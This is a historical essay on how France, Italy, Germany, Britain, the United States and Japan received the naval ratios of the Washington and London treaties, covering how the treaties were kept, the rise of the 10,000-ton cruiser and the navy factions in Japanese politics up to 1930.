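France had the world's fourth navy before the war, behind Britain, Germany and the United States and ahead of Japan and Italy. It was still fourth in 1921. Germany had dropped out of the ranking, but Japan had overtaken France while French factories made weapons for the armies on land, and Italy was catching up. The French navy therefore wanted the conference to measure strength as of 1912 to 1914. In a story Joel Blatt retells in Goldstein and Maurer, the treaty powers later asked a Spanish admiral to limit his fleet, and he agreed, depending on the year they used as the measure. When his British counterpart suggested 1921, he proposed 1588, the year of the Armada, instead.

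The French naval staff preferred a single low ceiling for every power, similar to the common upper limit that Japan proposed in 1934. If that failed, the staff wanted France to join Japan and Italy on a second level, with at least two-thirds of the British and American tonnage. But Hughes settled the ratio with Britain and Japan first. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records that France asked on 5 December to join the talks, fearing that the others would fix a principle that would later count against it.

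On 15 December Hughes told the French that their figure was 175,000 tons. They responded by claiming the right to build ten new battleships of 35,000 tons each, a total of 350,000 tons, which was twice Hughes's offer and more than Japan's share. The Spectator was unsure whether the claim was "purely formal". Two weeks earlier, the chief French naval expert, Vice Admiral Ferdinand de Bon, had warned Paris that the French figure was in trouble and that even the prime minister, Aristide Briand, thought it excessive. Briand later explained that the delegates had feared that Hughes would apply the ratio to smaller ships as well, so they may have asked for too much battleship tonnage to have something to give up.

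Hughes went over the delegates' heads and wrote to Briand, who was on his way to London. The Morning Oregonian's *Notes by Which Mr. Hughes Brought France Back in Line Are Published* (1921) printed the exchange. Hughes's case rested on three calculations:

- France had seven modern battleships, of about 164,000 tons. If it cut them in the same proportion as the United States was cutting its own, it would keep 102,000 tons. Including its older battleships in the calculation would raise this only to 136,000.
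- The United States was offering 175,000 tons, so France could keep all seven modern ships and add to them.
- Without a treaty, Britain and the United States would soon have more than a million tons each, over six times the French total. With the treaty they would have three times as much, so France's relative strength would double.

Hughes did not apply his own rule of existing strength to France. That rule would have given France about a fifth of the American tonnage, but he offered a third. He also wrote that it would be "most disappointing" if France spent hundreds of millions on battleships while Americans were anxious to help its economy recover. France owed the United States a great deal of money, and Blatt reads the remark as a threat.

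Briand gave way on 18 December, but only on capital ships, which he called "attacking ships". He said that parliament would never accept the same reductions in the cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines that defended France's coasts and colonies. His government then demanded 330,000 tons of light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. A third of what Hughes had proposed for the United States would have been 150,000 and 30,000 tons, so France was asking for the same submarine tonnage as the Americans.

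Battleships mattered much less to the French navy. It expected to fight Italy or Germany, and its main task would be to bring colonial troops across the Mediterranean from North Africa. Since 1920 it had prioritized cruisers and other light vessels over battleships. At a meeting of the national defence council on 26 December, the navy minister, Gabriel Guist'hau, said he would not spend "one centime" on the 175,000 tons. Briand regretted that nobody had told him earlier, because he could have traded battleships for lighter ships. Since the treaty set no totals for light ships and submarines, France was free to build the fleet it wanted.

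The public reaction was out of proportion to these losses. The nationalist writer Charles Maurras called the conference a second Trafalgar and later wrote that a king of France would have had Briand shot. Raymond Poincaré, a former president, wrote that Briand had come home with an empty suitcase. Briand's government fell in January 1922, partly over the conference. Poincaré replaced him but then took the treaty through parliament, with the declaration about maritime interests attached. His naval staff did not think France had made grave sacrifices. Their one lasting objection was to equality with Italy, and they advised against renewing the treaty unless France could end that equality.

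### Italy gains equality and tries to make it real

Italy was poorer than France and had the weakest of the five navies. The figures in the table are from Brian Sullivan's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, with percentages added.

| Measure | Italy (tons) | France (tons) | Italy as a share of France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships in service, summer 1914 | 286,000 | 689,000 | 42% |
| Warships in service or being built, autumn 1921 | 351,000 | 449,000 | 78% |
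| Modern battleships, late 1921 | 112,900 | 164,500 | 69% |
| Treaty ceiling for capital ships | 175,000 | 175,000 | 100% |
| Warships laid down or rebuilt, 1922 to June 1940 | 672,000 | 775,000 | 87% |

The Italian admirals wanted equality with France. Their government thought this unrealistic and told the delegation that it could settle for 80 to 90 percent. Admiral Alfredo Acton, the delegation's naval adviser, pressed for equality anyway. He told the Americans that it would keep the French navy small, and the British that it would keep France weak in the Mediterranean. Neither government liked the French attitude at the conference, and both came to support his proposal.

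Carlo Schanzer, who led the Italian delegation, at first feared that equality with France would be set at too high a figure, because France could afford to build up to it and Italy could not. Once he thought equality was possible, he approached Briand directly. He offered to stop calling for cuts in the French army if France accepted equality at sea, and threatened to embarrass France in front of the American public if it refused. Sullivan writes that Briand agreed. Briand said in 1922 that he had promised only not to object if the Italians claimed the same figure in capital ships, as long as lighter ships were treated separately. He had consulted de Bon, who saw no harm in it.

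The French and Italian governments therefore left Washington with different ideas of what they had agreed. Schanzer believed France had accepted equality in every class of ship. The French believed they had accepted it only in battleships, which they did not intend to build. In other classes, they believed Italy could have the same limit as France provided it was too high for Italy to reach, a position Blatt calls "The Parity that Meant Superiority".

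Italian politicians were mostly satisfied, though many would not say so in public. Sullivan judges that Italy gained more than any other country at the conference. It did not have to scrap any ships, and it was allowed up to a third of the Royal Navy's battleship tonnage. Even Benito Mussolini, who took power in October 1922 and despised much of what earlier governments had done, urged parliament to ratify the treaty.

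Mussolini then tried to turn Italy's legal equality with France into real equality. Between 1922 and 1939 Italy spent about 11 percent more on its navy than France did, though its national income was little more than 60 percent of France's. Italy got fewer ships for its money because some of it went to wars in Ethiopia and Spain, and because Italian steelmakers, protected from foreign competition, charged two and a half to four times the foreign price. It still came close to France in total construction. The equal treaty ratio cannot have been the only cause of this effort, since the two navies had planned to fight each other for decades, but it gave Italy a recognised claim to equality.

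The dispute also obstructed later negotiations. Neither France nor Italy took part in the Geneva conference of 1927, which McKercher attributes to their suspicion of each other in the Mediterranean. At London in 1930, the Italian foreign minister, Dino Grandi, offered to accept any total, however low, if no other continental European power had a higher one. The French wanted about 725,000 tons for their whole fleet by 1936 and would accept much less only in return for a new security guarantee, which they did not get. They argued that France also had to defend an Atlantic coast and a worldwide empire, so a fleet equal to Italy's would leave it weaker in the Mediterranean.

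This was a real military argument, but compromise was also difficult because the French figure determined whether Italy could match it. France and Italy stayed out of the London treaty's tonnage limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which bound only Britain, the United States and Japan. The treaty also had to let those three exceed their limits if another country's naval building threatened them. British mediators produced a Franco-Italian compromise in March 1931, but it collapsed within weeks.

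### Germany welcomes 35 percent

Germany had no place in the Washington ranking because the Versailles treaty of 1919 had already disarmed it. According to Blatt, Germany could keep 108,000 tons of active warships and 36,000 in reserve. The Versailles treaty banned German submarines and limited any new German battleship to 10,000 tons, less than a third of the Washington treaty's limit.

In March 1935 Adolf Hitler openly rejected the military limits of Versailles. Two months later he offered to limit the German navy to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. His envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, insisted that Britain accept the figure before the two sides discussed anything else. Britain agreed within days, because it expected Germany to rearm anyway and preferred some limit to none. In notes exchanged on 18 June 1935, the two governments set German tonnage at 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's,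 a ratio that would in principle apply to each class of ship. Germany could build up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, and could eventually match it if it gave notice.

At British strength in 1935, a 35 percent share gave Germany roughly 420,000 tons, nearly three times the Versailles limit. German shipyards would need years to build that much. In capital ships, 35 percent of the British ceiling was 183,750 tons, slightly more than France was allowed under the Washington treaty, although Hitler told the Reichstag that the German fleet as a whole would remain smaller than the French.

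Hitler valued the way the naval agreement with Britain was made at least as much as its terms. Germany had proposed this limit and signed it as Britain's negotiating partner, whereas the victors had dictated the limits at Versailles. By signing without waiting for French consent, Britain accepted that the naval clauses of Versailles no longer had force, only two months after it had joined France and Italy in condemning German rearmament. Ribbentrop later recalled that Hitler called the day of the signing the happiest of his life.

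The satisfaction lasted less than four years. In December 1938 Germany claimed equality in submarines, as the agreement allowed. In January 1939 Hitler approved Plan Z, which called for a fleet far above the 35 percent limit. He renounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, blaming Britain's guarantee to Poland, which he described as part of a policy of encircling Germany. The German surface fleet was still well below its limit, so the ratio had not yet held back its construction. Hitler had accepted a low ratio while he wanted British goodwill, and he abandoned it once he no longer expected any.

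### Why similar shares had different receptions

| Power | Share of British capital-ship tonnage | Change in position | Main comparison | First reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 100% | From first to joint first | United States | Acceptance, with objections to the building holiday |
| France | 33% | From fourth to joint fourth | Italy | Public anger, private relief |
| Italy | 33% | From fifth to joint fourth | France | Satisfaction |
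| Germany | 35% | From a dictated limit to an agreed one | Britain | Delight |

The size of a country's share explains very little about how the country reacted to it. France and Italy received the same share and reacted in opposite ways, and Germany celebrated a share only slightly larger than the French one that had helped bring down Briand.

The change in a power's rank better explains its reaction. Italy and Germany had moved up and were pleased, while France believed that it had moved down. Britain fits this pattern less well, since it lost the most famous naval position in the world but protested less than France. This was probably partly because British leaders had already given up hope of outbuilding the Americans when the conference met. French leaders still hoped to stay ahead of Italy, and had good reason to think they could.

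It therefore also seems to have mattered which country a power was ranked equal with. Britain was paired with the United States, a richer country that it could call a partner and did not expect to fight, while France was paired with Italy, a poorer neighbour that French admirals saw as a likely enemy. Equality with Italy was the only part of the capital-ship settlement that the French navy still opposed once it had stopped worrying about the tonnage.

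These are only four cases, and they differed in other ways. France could build as many cruisers and submarines as it liked, which made an unwelcome ratio much easier to accept. Hitler and Mussolini also wanted far more than recognition, so we can't safely conclude that a better ratio could have satisfied either of them.

Japan is harder to place because its delegation and the Americans disagreed about its relative naval strength before the treaty. The 60 percent ratio raised Japan's position by Hughes's count but lowered it by the Japanese count.

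## Did the limits hold, and where did the competition go?

All five powers kept the treaty's main terms, whether or not they liked their shares. They scrapped the ships on its lists, as the U.S. Naval Institute records, and stopped racing to build battleships. Between 1922 and the end of 1936, the United States and Japan began no new battleships, and Britain began only the two that the *Mutsu* settlement allowed. But the navies went on competing in cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, and rebuilt their old battleships, so the treaty's ranking described a shrinking part of naval strength.

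### Ships scrapped and money saved

The United States had fifteen unfinished capital ships. It completed two as battleships, converted two into aircraft carriers and destroyed the other eleven, which would have totaled roughly 465,000 tons. Japan abandoned fourteen ships, some not yet begun, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

Japanese military spending fell from 47.8 percent of government expenditure in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930. Oh takes these figures from Jerome Cohen's history of the Japanese economy and adds that total expenditure hardly changed, so military spending itself must have fallen by about two-fifths.

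The treaty accounts for only part of the fall in spending. The figures include the army, which it did not limit, and they start near the peak of a naval build-up. *Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) puts Japanese naval spending at $85 million in 1917 and $245 million in 1921. Japan then went through bank failures in 1922, the Tokyo earthquake of 1923 and a financial panic in 1927. Both main parties also wanted to return to the gold standard, which gave them another reason to hold spending down. The finance minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, won a cut of 50 million yen in the navy ministry's 1925 estimates despite the ministry's opposition.

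Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions governments had already made. He quotes Katō Tomosaburō saying of the plan for sixteen capital ships, "I want to scrap it when given a chance." Katō did need a way out of a programme Japan could not afford, but none of the three governments had been willing to stop alone. The treaty let each cancel its ships knowing that its rivals would do the same.

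### Checking compliance without inspectors

The treaty required each government to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement capital ship or carrier, and to declare the ship's tonnage and main dimensions. The five powers did not set up an inspectorate to check these reports. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar treaties by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, found no sign that the negotiators had considered one.

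Naval attachés, naval officers posted to embassies, could compare these declarations with what they saw and read. Mark Munson, an American naval officer, writes that around the time of the conference the attachés in Tokyo relied heavily on newspapers, the Japanese navy's professional journals and officers' speeches.

This was usually enough because a battleship was very hard to hide. It took years to build, only a few yards had a large enough slipway, and parliaments had to vote large sums for it. A breach by one power also released the others from the treaty. If Japan had secretly begun an extra battleship, it would have risked an open race with the United States, which Katō had accepted a 60 percent ratio to avoid.

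According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the attachés rarely complained that they lacked information, except about the Pacific islands Japan governed under a League mandate. Japan kept foreign naval observers out of the islands, and American officers came to suspect that it was secretly fortifying them. The agency's study found nothing in Japanese records to support this. Even so, the suspicion helped convince American officials that Japan would not honour its treaties, and officers who had once scorned inspections began to want them. Keeping observers out may well have hurt Japan more than it helped.

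The study also compares the naval treaties with the Versailles treaty. Allied commissions inspected Germany, which repeatedly broke its limits, while the naval powers had no inspectors and mostly kept to their limits. The study concludes that states tend to honour terms they have negotiated and evade terms imposed on them. This is plausible, but inspectors find breaches that attachés miss, and the study probably judged the naval powers too generously on the weight of their ships.

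### Ships heavier than declared

An attaché could count ships much more easily than he could judge their displacement. Standard displacement excluded fuel, and the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in that condition. A ship that sat low in the water might be over the limit or just full of oil.

Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes extensive cheating by Japan, Italy and Germany, including a supposed 10,000-ton ship that weighed about 12,000. An earlier post on the blog names Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers as probably the worst offenders. Italy began two *Littorio*-class battleships in 1934, while the Washington treaty was in force. It was entitled to build new battleships by then, but these exceeded 40,000 tons, and the limit was 35,000.

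The signatories also disagreed over what the rules meant. When the United States altered some of its old battleships so that their guns could point higher and fire further, Britain argued that this broke the treaty.

An extra 15 or 20 percent of weight gave a designer room for armour or machinery that a rival who kept to the limit had to leave out. That could matter a good deal in a fight between two ships, but it mattered much less to the balance between fleets. The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan twelve heavy cruisers. If each had been 2,000 tons overweight, the total excess would have been 24,000 tons, less than one full-sized battleship. Naval Gazing makes a similar point about single ships, arguing that it was better to face a 12,000-ton cruiser than a 20,000-ton one with 10-inch guns.

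### The 10,000-ton cruiser

Before 1922 a cruiser normally weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. The treaty allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The major navies soon treated these maximums as the standard, since a smaller cruiser might have to fight one built to the limit. Fanning recounts that in 1923 Japan started on four 10,000-ton cruisers and the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the American navy on ship design, asked for sixteen.

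The three navies wanted these "treaty cruisers" for different reasons:

- Japan planned to use cruisers to break through the screen of smaller ships around the American fleet before the main battle. Costlow cites Asada's finding that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for battleships.
- Britain needed cruisers to guard its trade routes. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, also hoped that building them would relieve unemployment in the shipyards.
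- The United States had few bases in the Pacific and had agreed not to improve most of them, so its officers wanted ships that could steam 10,000 miles without refuelling.

The ships were awkward compromises because the General Board wanted 8-inch guns and a speed of 35 knots, which left little weight for armour. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds, compared with 100 for a 6-inch shell, so the crew needed machinery to load it and fired more slowly. British engineers also struggled with the 8-inch gun, and the Admiralty's director of gunnery development half-heartedly suggested abolishing it.

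The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, concluded that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers, but the trend had started earlier. During the war American officers had admired Britain's *Hawkins* class, of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and in 1920 an American admiral proposed ten scout cruisers of 10,000 tons. Hughes's limit also followed the General Board's advice. The treaty gave every other navy a reason to build cruisers of a size that the American navy already favoured.

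### Carriers, submarines and rebuilt battleships

The treaty allowed navies to convert some of their unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. The United States converted two battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the 1923 earthquake wrecked the *Amagi*, so it converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. France converted the battleship *Béarn*. These navies acquired large carriers while the type was still experimental, using hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap.

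Japan also wanted larger and faster submarines, and destroyers that could attack with torpedoes at night. These would wear down the American fleet during its long voyage across the Pacific, so that Japan's smaller number of battleships might be enough when it arrived. In 1925 Admiral Edward Eberle, the American chief of naval operations, recommended longer-range submarines and more carrier aircraft to compensate for the bases that the United States could not build. The freeze on Pacific bases, like the tonnage limits, therefore changed what navies built.

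The treaty also let navies improve the battleships they kept by adding up to 3,000 tons to each for protection against aircraft and submarines. According to Osprey Publishing, Japan began with its four battlecruisers in 1924, adding armour without upgrading the engines, which made the ships slower. After the London treaty of 1930 it rebuilt its battle fleet far more radically. This work took enormous amounts of money and labour, though it is doubtful how far it could make up for designs that predated the First World War.

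### The Geneva conference of 1927

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August but reached no agreement, mainly because Britain and the United States, which already had equal battleship limits, disagreed about what equality in cruisers meant.

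The Americans proposed limiting themselves and Britain to 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each, and Japan to three-fifths of that. They planned to build 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons. The British said they needed 70 cruisers to protect their trade, and could afford that many only if most were smaller. They proposed a separate class of light cruisers of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Their 70 ships would have totaled about 560,000 tons. The table shows how many cruisers each navy could have had under an equal limit if it built the size it preferred.

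| Equal limit for each navy | American cruisers of 10,000 tons | British cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tons | 30 | 40, at 7,500 tons each |
| 560,000 tons | 56 | 70, at an average of 8,000 tons |

The lower limit would have left Britain 30 cruisers short of what it thought it needed, while under the higher one the United States would have had to build more than twice as many as it planned or accept equality only on paper. The Americans could not switch to smaller ships, because these lacked the range for the Pacific without a network of bases like the one Britain had across its empire.

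Tonnage had been a workable measure for battleships because the leading navies wanted ships of similar size. But the Americans wanted larger cruisers than the British did, so equal tonnage would have given Britain more cruisers, while equal numbers would have given the United States the more powerful fleet. The British therefore had a practical reason, as well as wounded pride, to fear that nominal parity would mean American superiority, a fear Churchill had expressed to the Cabinet.

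Poor diplomacy worsened a difficult problem. The U.S. Naval Institute describes how each delegation misjudged what the others wanted. Just before the talks, Admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth", and later the senior American diplomat publicly lost his temper with the British. Neither Coolidge nor Baldwin staked much prestige on success. Naval officers also received much of the blame, and according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, someone compared the conference to inviting bookmakers and jockeys to abolish horse racing.

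The failure alarmed few people at the time. Churchill dismissed the quarrel as one over "silly little cruisers" and thought economics would restrain navies better than treaties. Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers in 1929, but the London treaty settled the dispute the next year by allowing the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones.

### An American fleet below its rank

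The American battle fleet was about as large as the treaty allowed, but the rest of the navy fell short of the country's place in the ranking. The United States commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923. In December 1924 Congress authorised eight 10,000-ton cruisers but initially funded only two. The carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, at 33,000 tons each, used about half of the American carrier allowance, and the navy did not begin another carrier until 1931. In the five years after the conference, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

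Congress began cutting naval spending soon after the treaty. A House subcommittee took $100 million off the navy's 1923 budget, and its chairman, Patrick Kelley, pointed out that spending would still be double the pre-war level. Officers complained that the navy could no longer maintain its ships properly, and four battleships broke down during manoeuvres in 1924.

Both supporters and opponents of a larger American navy appealed to the treaty. William Shearer, a publicist for a larger navy, used the 5:5:3 ratio as a target to show how far the fleet had declined, and claimed that Britain had four times as many cruisers as the United States. Congressman Thomas Blanton of Texas replied that the country didn't need to spend more because the Washington treaties had already given it parity in battleships, and probably in other ships too.

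Some later critics blamed the treaties for American weakness. Costlow argues that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that a future treaty might limit or scrap. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on weapons policy, notes that opponents of nuclear arms control drew heavily on this history. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study instead blames American reluctance to build, and suggests that the gap with Japan might have been wider without limits on Japanese ships. The study's explanation is more convincing because the treaty allowed a larger American fleet than Congress would pay for, although the hope of further limits did give Congress a respectable reason to wait.

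The policy changed under Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in 1933. He soon ordered nearly $250 million of naval construction, and a year later persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships. Until then, Japan was in a better overall position than the 60 percent ratio would have given it. Its officers resented being ranked below an American fleet that, apart from its battleships, was largely unbuilt.

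### Hedley Bull's argument about substitutes

In 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that the naval treaties' limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on alternatives, particularly carriers and submarines. He warned that something similar could happen if the two superpowers limited only their intercontinental weapons. Ernest May summarises Bull's argument in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer.

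A limit on one weapon does not remove the rivalry that made states want it, and it frees money, factories and engineers that they can use for weapons the agreement leaves out. But it is hard to show that the limit caused a shift to other weapons, since navies might have built them anyway.

| Type of ship | Limit on each navy's total in 1922 | Plans before the treaty | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
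| Cruisers | None | Ten of 10,000 tons in an American proposal of 1920; twelve cruisers in Japan's 1920 programme | 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became the standard |
| Submarines | None | 28 in Japan's 1920 programme | Japan and the United States sought greater range |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan | Two in Japan's 1920 programme | Navies converted unfinished capital ships |

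Bull's argument fits cruisers best. The spread of a single maximum design and the Japanese idea of a substitute battleship both suggest the treaty's influence, although navies had wanted large cruisers before 1922. His argument is weaker for submarines, because Japan already planned to build many and France had turned to lighter vessels in 1920 for reasons that had little to do with Washington.

The treaty's effect on carriers is harder to judge. It limited their total tonnage, but the limits were so far above what navies then had that they left plenty of room to grow. Interest in air power was also growing before the conference. In 1921 the American airman Billy Mitchell had shown that bombers could sink an old German battleship, and aircraft improved quickly in the following years regardless of what navies agreed. Carriers would almost certainly have become important without the treaty.

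But they would probably have done so more slowly, because without the treaty the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would have been battlecruisers, and carriers would have had to compete with a full battleship programme for money. Eberle's recommendations of 1925 also show that the treaty gave American officers a practical reason to look for new ways of fighting.

The new cruisers fell far short of replacing the lost capital ships. The sixteen that the General Board requested would have totalled 160,000 tons, about a third of the weight of the eleven capital ships that the United States had destroyed, and Congress was slow to pay for even half of them. The British naval staff's seventeen cruisers would have come closer, at 170,000 tons, somewhat less than the four battlecruisers that Britain had given up, but the Labour government of 1924 cut the number it was about to build from eight to five.

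## How did the ratio become a grievance in Japanese politics?

For eight years after the Washington conference, the ratio angered Japan's naval officers far more than its politicians or its public. In June 1930 crowds cheered the delegates who had just signed a second naval treaty, which gave Japan a smaller total tonnage than the United States. Within four years the navy had forced out many of the officers who supported the treaties, and the navy minister had announced that Japan would demand different ratios.

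### Two factions in one navy

Katō Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and was also navy minister for nearly a year. Carrying out the treaty meant dismissing officers as well as scrapping ships. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. According to Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the dismissals caused more discontent in the navy than the loss of the ships, and the cut at the Academy was an even greater shock.

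The officers who shared Katō's views became known as the treaty faction. Most held posts in the Navy Ministry, which managed the budget and dealt with the cabinet. Their opponents, the fleet faction, followed Vice Admiral Katō Kanji and were strongest among officers at sea and in the Naval General Staff, which drew up war plans. By 1930 the ministry's leading supporters of naval limits had spent little time in important fleet commands, while Katō Kanji and his ally Suetsugu Nobumasa had never held an important post in the ministry.

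The fleet faction was a minority, but it won an early victory in February 1923, when the government adopted a revised Imperial National Defence Policy. The army and navy staffs had agreed on it before they consulted Katō Tomosaburō, who was dying of cancer and consented reluctantly. The policy made the United States the chief hypothetical enemy of both services, although the army had previously put Russia first. It predicted that American economic expansion in China and prejudice against Japanese immigrants would "sooner or later" make a clash inevitable. Katō had accepted 60 percent to avoid such a war. He died in August 1923, and his plan to let civilians serve as navy minister was never carried out.

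Only a year after Japan signed the treaty, its secret defence policy therefore contradicted its reasons for signing. This had little immediate effect on diplomacy because the cabinet and the Foreign Ministry still decided what Japan would offer at conferences.

The ratio also affected how the fleet trained. Katō Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926 and ordered dangerous night exercises to make up in skill for what the navy lacked in ships. One night in August 1927, a double collision involving four cruisers caused 120 casualties. He told his commanders afterwards that they needed more of these drills, to which the navy had devoted itself since accepting the ratio. A cruise to Australia and New Zealand by a fleet of 56 American vessels in 1925 seemed to justify the effort, because he took it as a rehearsal for an attack across the Pacific.

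### The Immigration Act of 1924

Under the Gentlemen's Agreement of 1908, Japan itself limited emigration to the United States, and in return the Americans did not exclude Japanese by law, as they had the Chinese since 1882. In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled that Japanese immigrants could not become citizens. The Immigration Act of 1924 then barred all immigrants ineligible for citizenship. Southern and eastern Europeans, whom Congress also wanted to keep out, still received quotas. A quota on the same terms would have admitted very few Japanese, so the ban affected Japan's standing more than the number of immigrants.

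The bill dominated Japanese discussion of foreign affairs for months, and its passage set off protests across the country that gradually died down. Shidehara Kijūrō, who became foreign minister that year, thought a formal protest would not change American minds and would only inflame opinion in both countries. Oh shows that the Act did not shift Japan's naval policy. Japanese governments attended the Geneva naval conference in 1927, signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact against war in 1928 and negotiated further naval limits in 1930.

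After Congress singled out the Japanese for exclusion in the Immigration Act of 1924, opponents of the treaty could present the smaller fleet and the closed border as two expressions of the same contempt. The treaty itself did not mention race, and it ranked Japan above France and Italy. Katō Kanji blamed the Act on the timid diplomacy that had accepted the 60 percent ratio. In 1934 Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, told the American diplomat Norman Davis that hostility to the ratio really came from resentment of the Act. He said the Japanese believed that the Act branded them as an inferior race and saw this reflected in the ratio.

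President Roosevelt dismissed this as a "smoke screen". The dates partly support him. The navy had wanted 70 percent since 1907, long before the Act, and Matsudaira had helped to negotiate another unequal treaty six years after it. Complaints of racial prejudice had also appeared in the defence policy of 1923, before Congress acted. But Matsudaira was describing public hostility, and few ordinary people could have had strong views on cruiser tonnage. Even if the Act did not create the navy's demands, it gave the public a simple reason to resent a ratio whose military purpose was hard to follow.

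### A minimum or a bargaining figure?

The Japanese navy expected the Americans to propose 60 percent for auxiliary ships too. In 1923 a navy committee suggested that Japan first ask for parity and then settle for 80 percent. The navy rejected this in favour of its traditional 70 percent, but its leaders disagreed about whether that was the least Japan could safely accept or a figure from which it could bargain.

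The disagreement came into the open at Geneva in 1927. Japan's chief delegates, Admiral Saitō Makoto and the diplomat Ishii Kikujirō, treated 70 percent as a guide for negotiation. They worked out a compromise with the British that would have given Japan 65 percent in cruisers and destroyers and an equal 60,000 tons of submarines. The delegation calculated that this came to 68.7 percent overall. The vice-minister of the navy, Ōsumi Mineo, who was close to Katō Kanji, ordered the delegates to withdraw the plan. He warned that British and American pressure might force Japan "to resolve to fight to the death". The conference ended because of a dispute between Britain and the United States, before the Japanese had to resolve their disagreement.

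Japanese planners themselves considered anything above two-thirds of American strength sufficient. The Geneva compromise exceeded that level overall, though its figure for cruisers and destroyers fell just short. The navy had asked for 70 percent for so long that any lower number had come to look like surrender.

In September 1928 a committee under Vice Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō, a former aide to Katō Tomosaburō, produced a study to guide future policy. The committee found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" because it restrained two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. It also thought relations with the United States had greatly improved, though dissenters predicted war over the China market. Yet both the committee and the dissenters considered 70 percent in auxiliary ships essential. The committee argued that Japan had accepted 60 percent in battleships only in return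 for the freeze on Pacific bases, and had not given up its claim in other classes.

The treaty faction had therefore endorsed the same number as its opponents, though some of its members were willing to accept less. Rear Admiral Hori Teikichi, who headed the ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau in 1930, believed the size of the navy was a political and budgetary question for the government to decide. Katō Kanji, by contrast, had come to think even 70 percent was too little.

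### The London treaty of 1930

Hamaguchi Osachi, who became prime minister in 1929, wanted to cut spending and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States. He needed a naval agreement for both purposes. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, his cabinet resolved on 26 November 1929 to ask for three things:

- 70 percent of the American total in auxiliary ships;
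- 70 percent in heavy cruisers, the 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns;
- 78,000 tons of submarines, whatever other navies had.

Hamaguchi sent Wakatsuki Reijirō, a former prime minister and finance minister, to lead the delegation. Wakatsuki privately thought 65 or 67 percent would be acceptable. Katō Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, did not trust the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, to hold out, so he arranged for his friend Admiral Abo Kiyokazu to go as the senior naval adviser and keep watch on Takarabe. The civilians and the naval officers soon sent conflicting reports to Tokyo through separate channels. When Wakatsuki used Matsudaira's embassy codes to keep his telegrams from the naval delegates, the navy deciphered them.

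On 13 March 1930 Matsudaira and the American senator David Reed agreed on the compromise that formed the basis of the treaty. The table gives the limits for the end of 1936, taken from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with totals and percentages added.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States |
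|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All auxiliary ships | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan's overall tonnage was about 1,300 tons short of 70 percent of the American total, less than the weight of one large destroyer. The treaty also delayed the effect of the lower ratio for heavy cruisers. The United States could have eighteen to Japan's twelve, but it planned to complete only fifteen by 1935 and agreed that the last three would not enter service before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until then, Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage would be 72 percent of the American figure. Wakatsuki thought he had obtained nearly everything the cabinet wanted.

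The naval advisers thought he had obtained the least important part. Katō Kanji called the offer the crust of a pie without the filling. The navy needed heavy cruisers and submarines to wear down the American fleet before the main battle. A 1929 staff study credited 8-inch guns with twice the firepower of 6-inch ones and warned that the new cruisers' long range would link the scattered American bases. The treaty gave Japan parity with Britain and the United States in submarines, but the navy would gladly have traded it for more boats. Japanese submarines would be hunting battleships, not other submarines, so their number mattered more than parity, and the limit was a third below the 78,000 tons Japan had requested.

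He also cared about rank. On 5 February he had written to Abo that the real issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". He had also asked for more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression that he could use to arouse the public and pressure the government.

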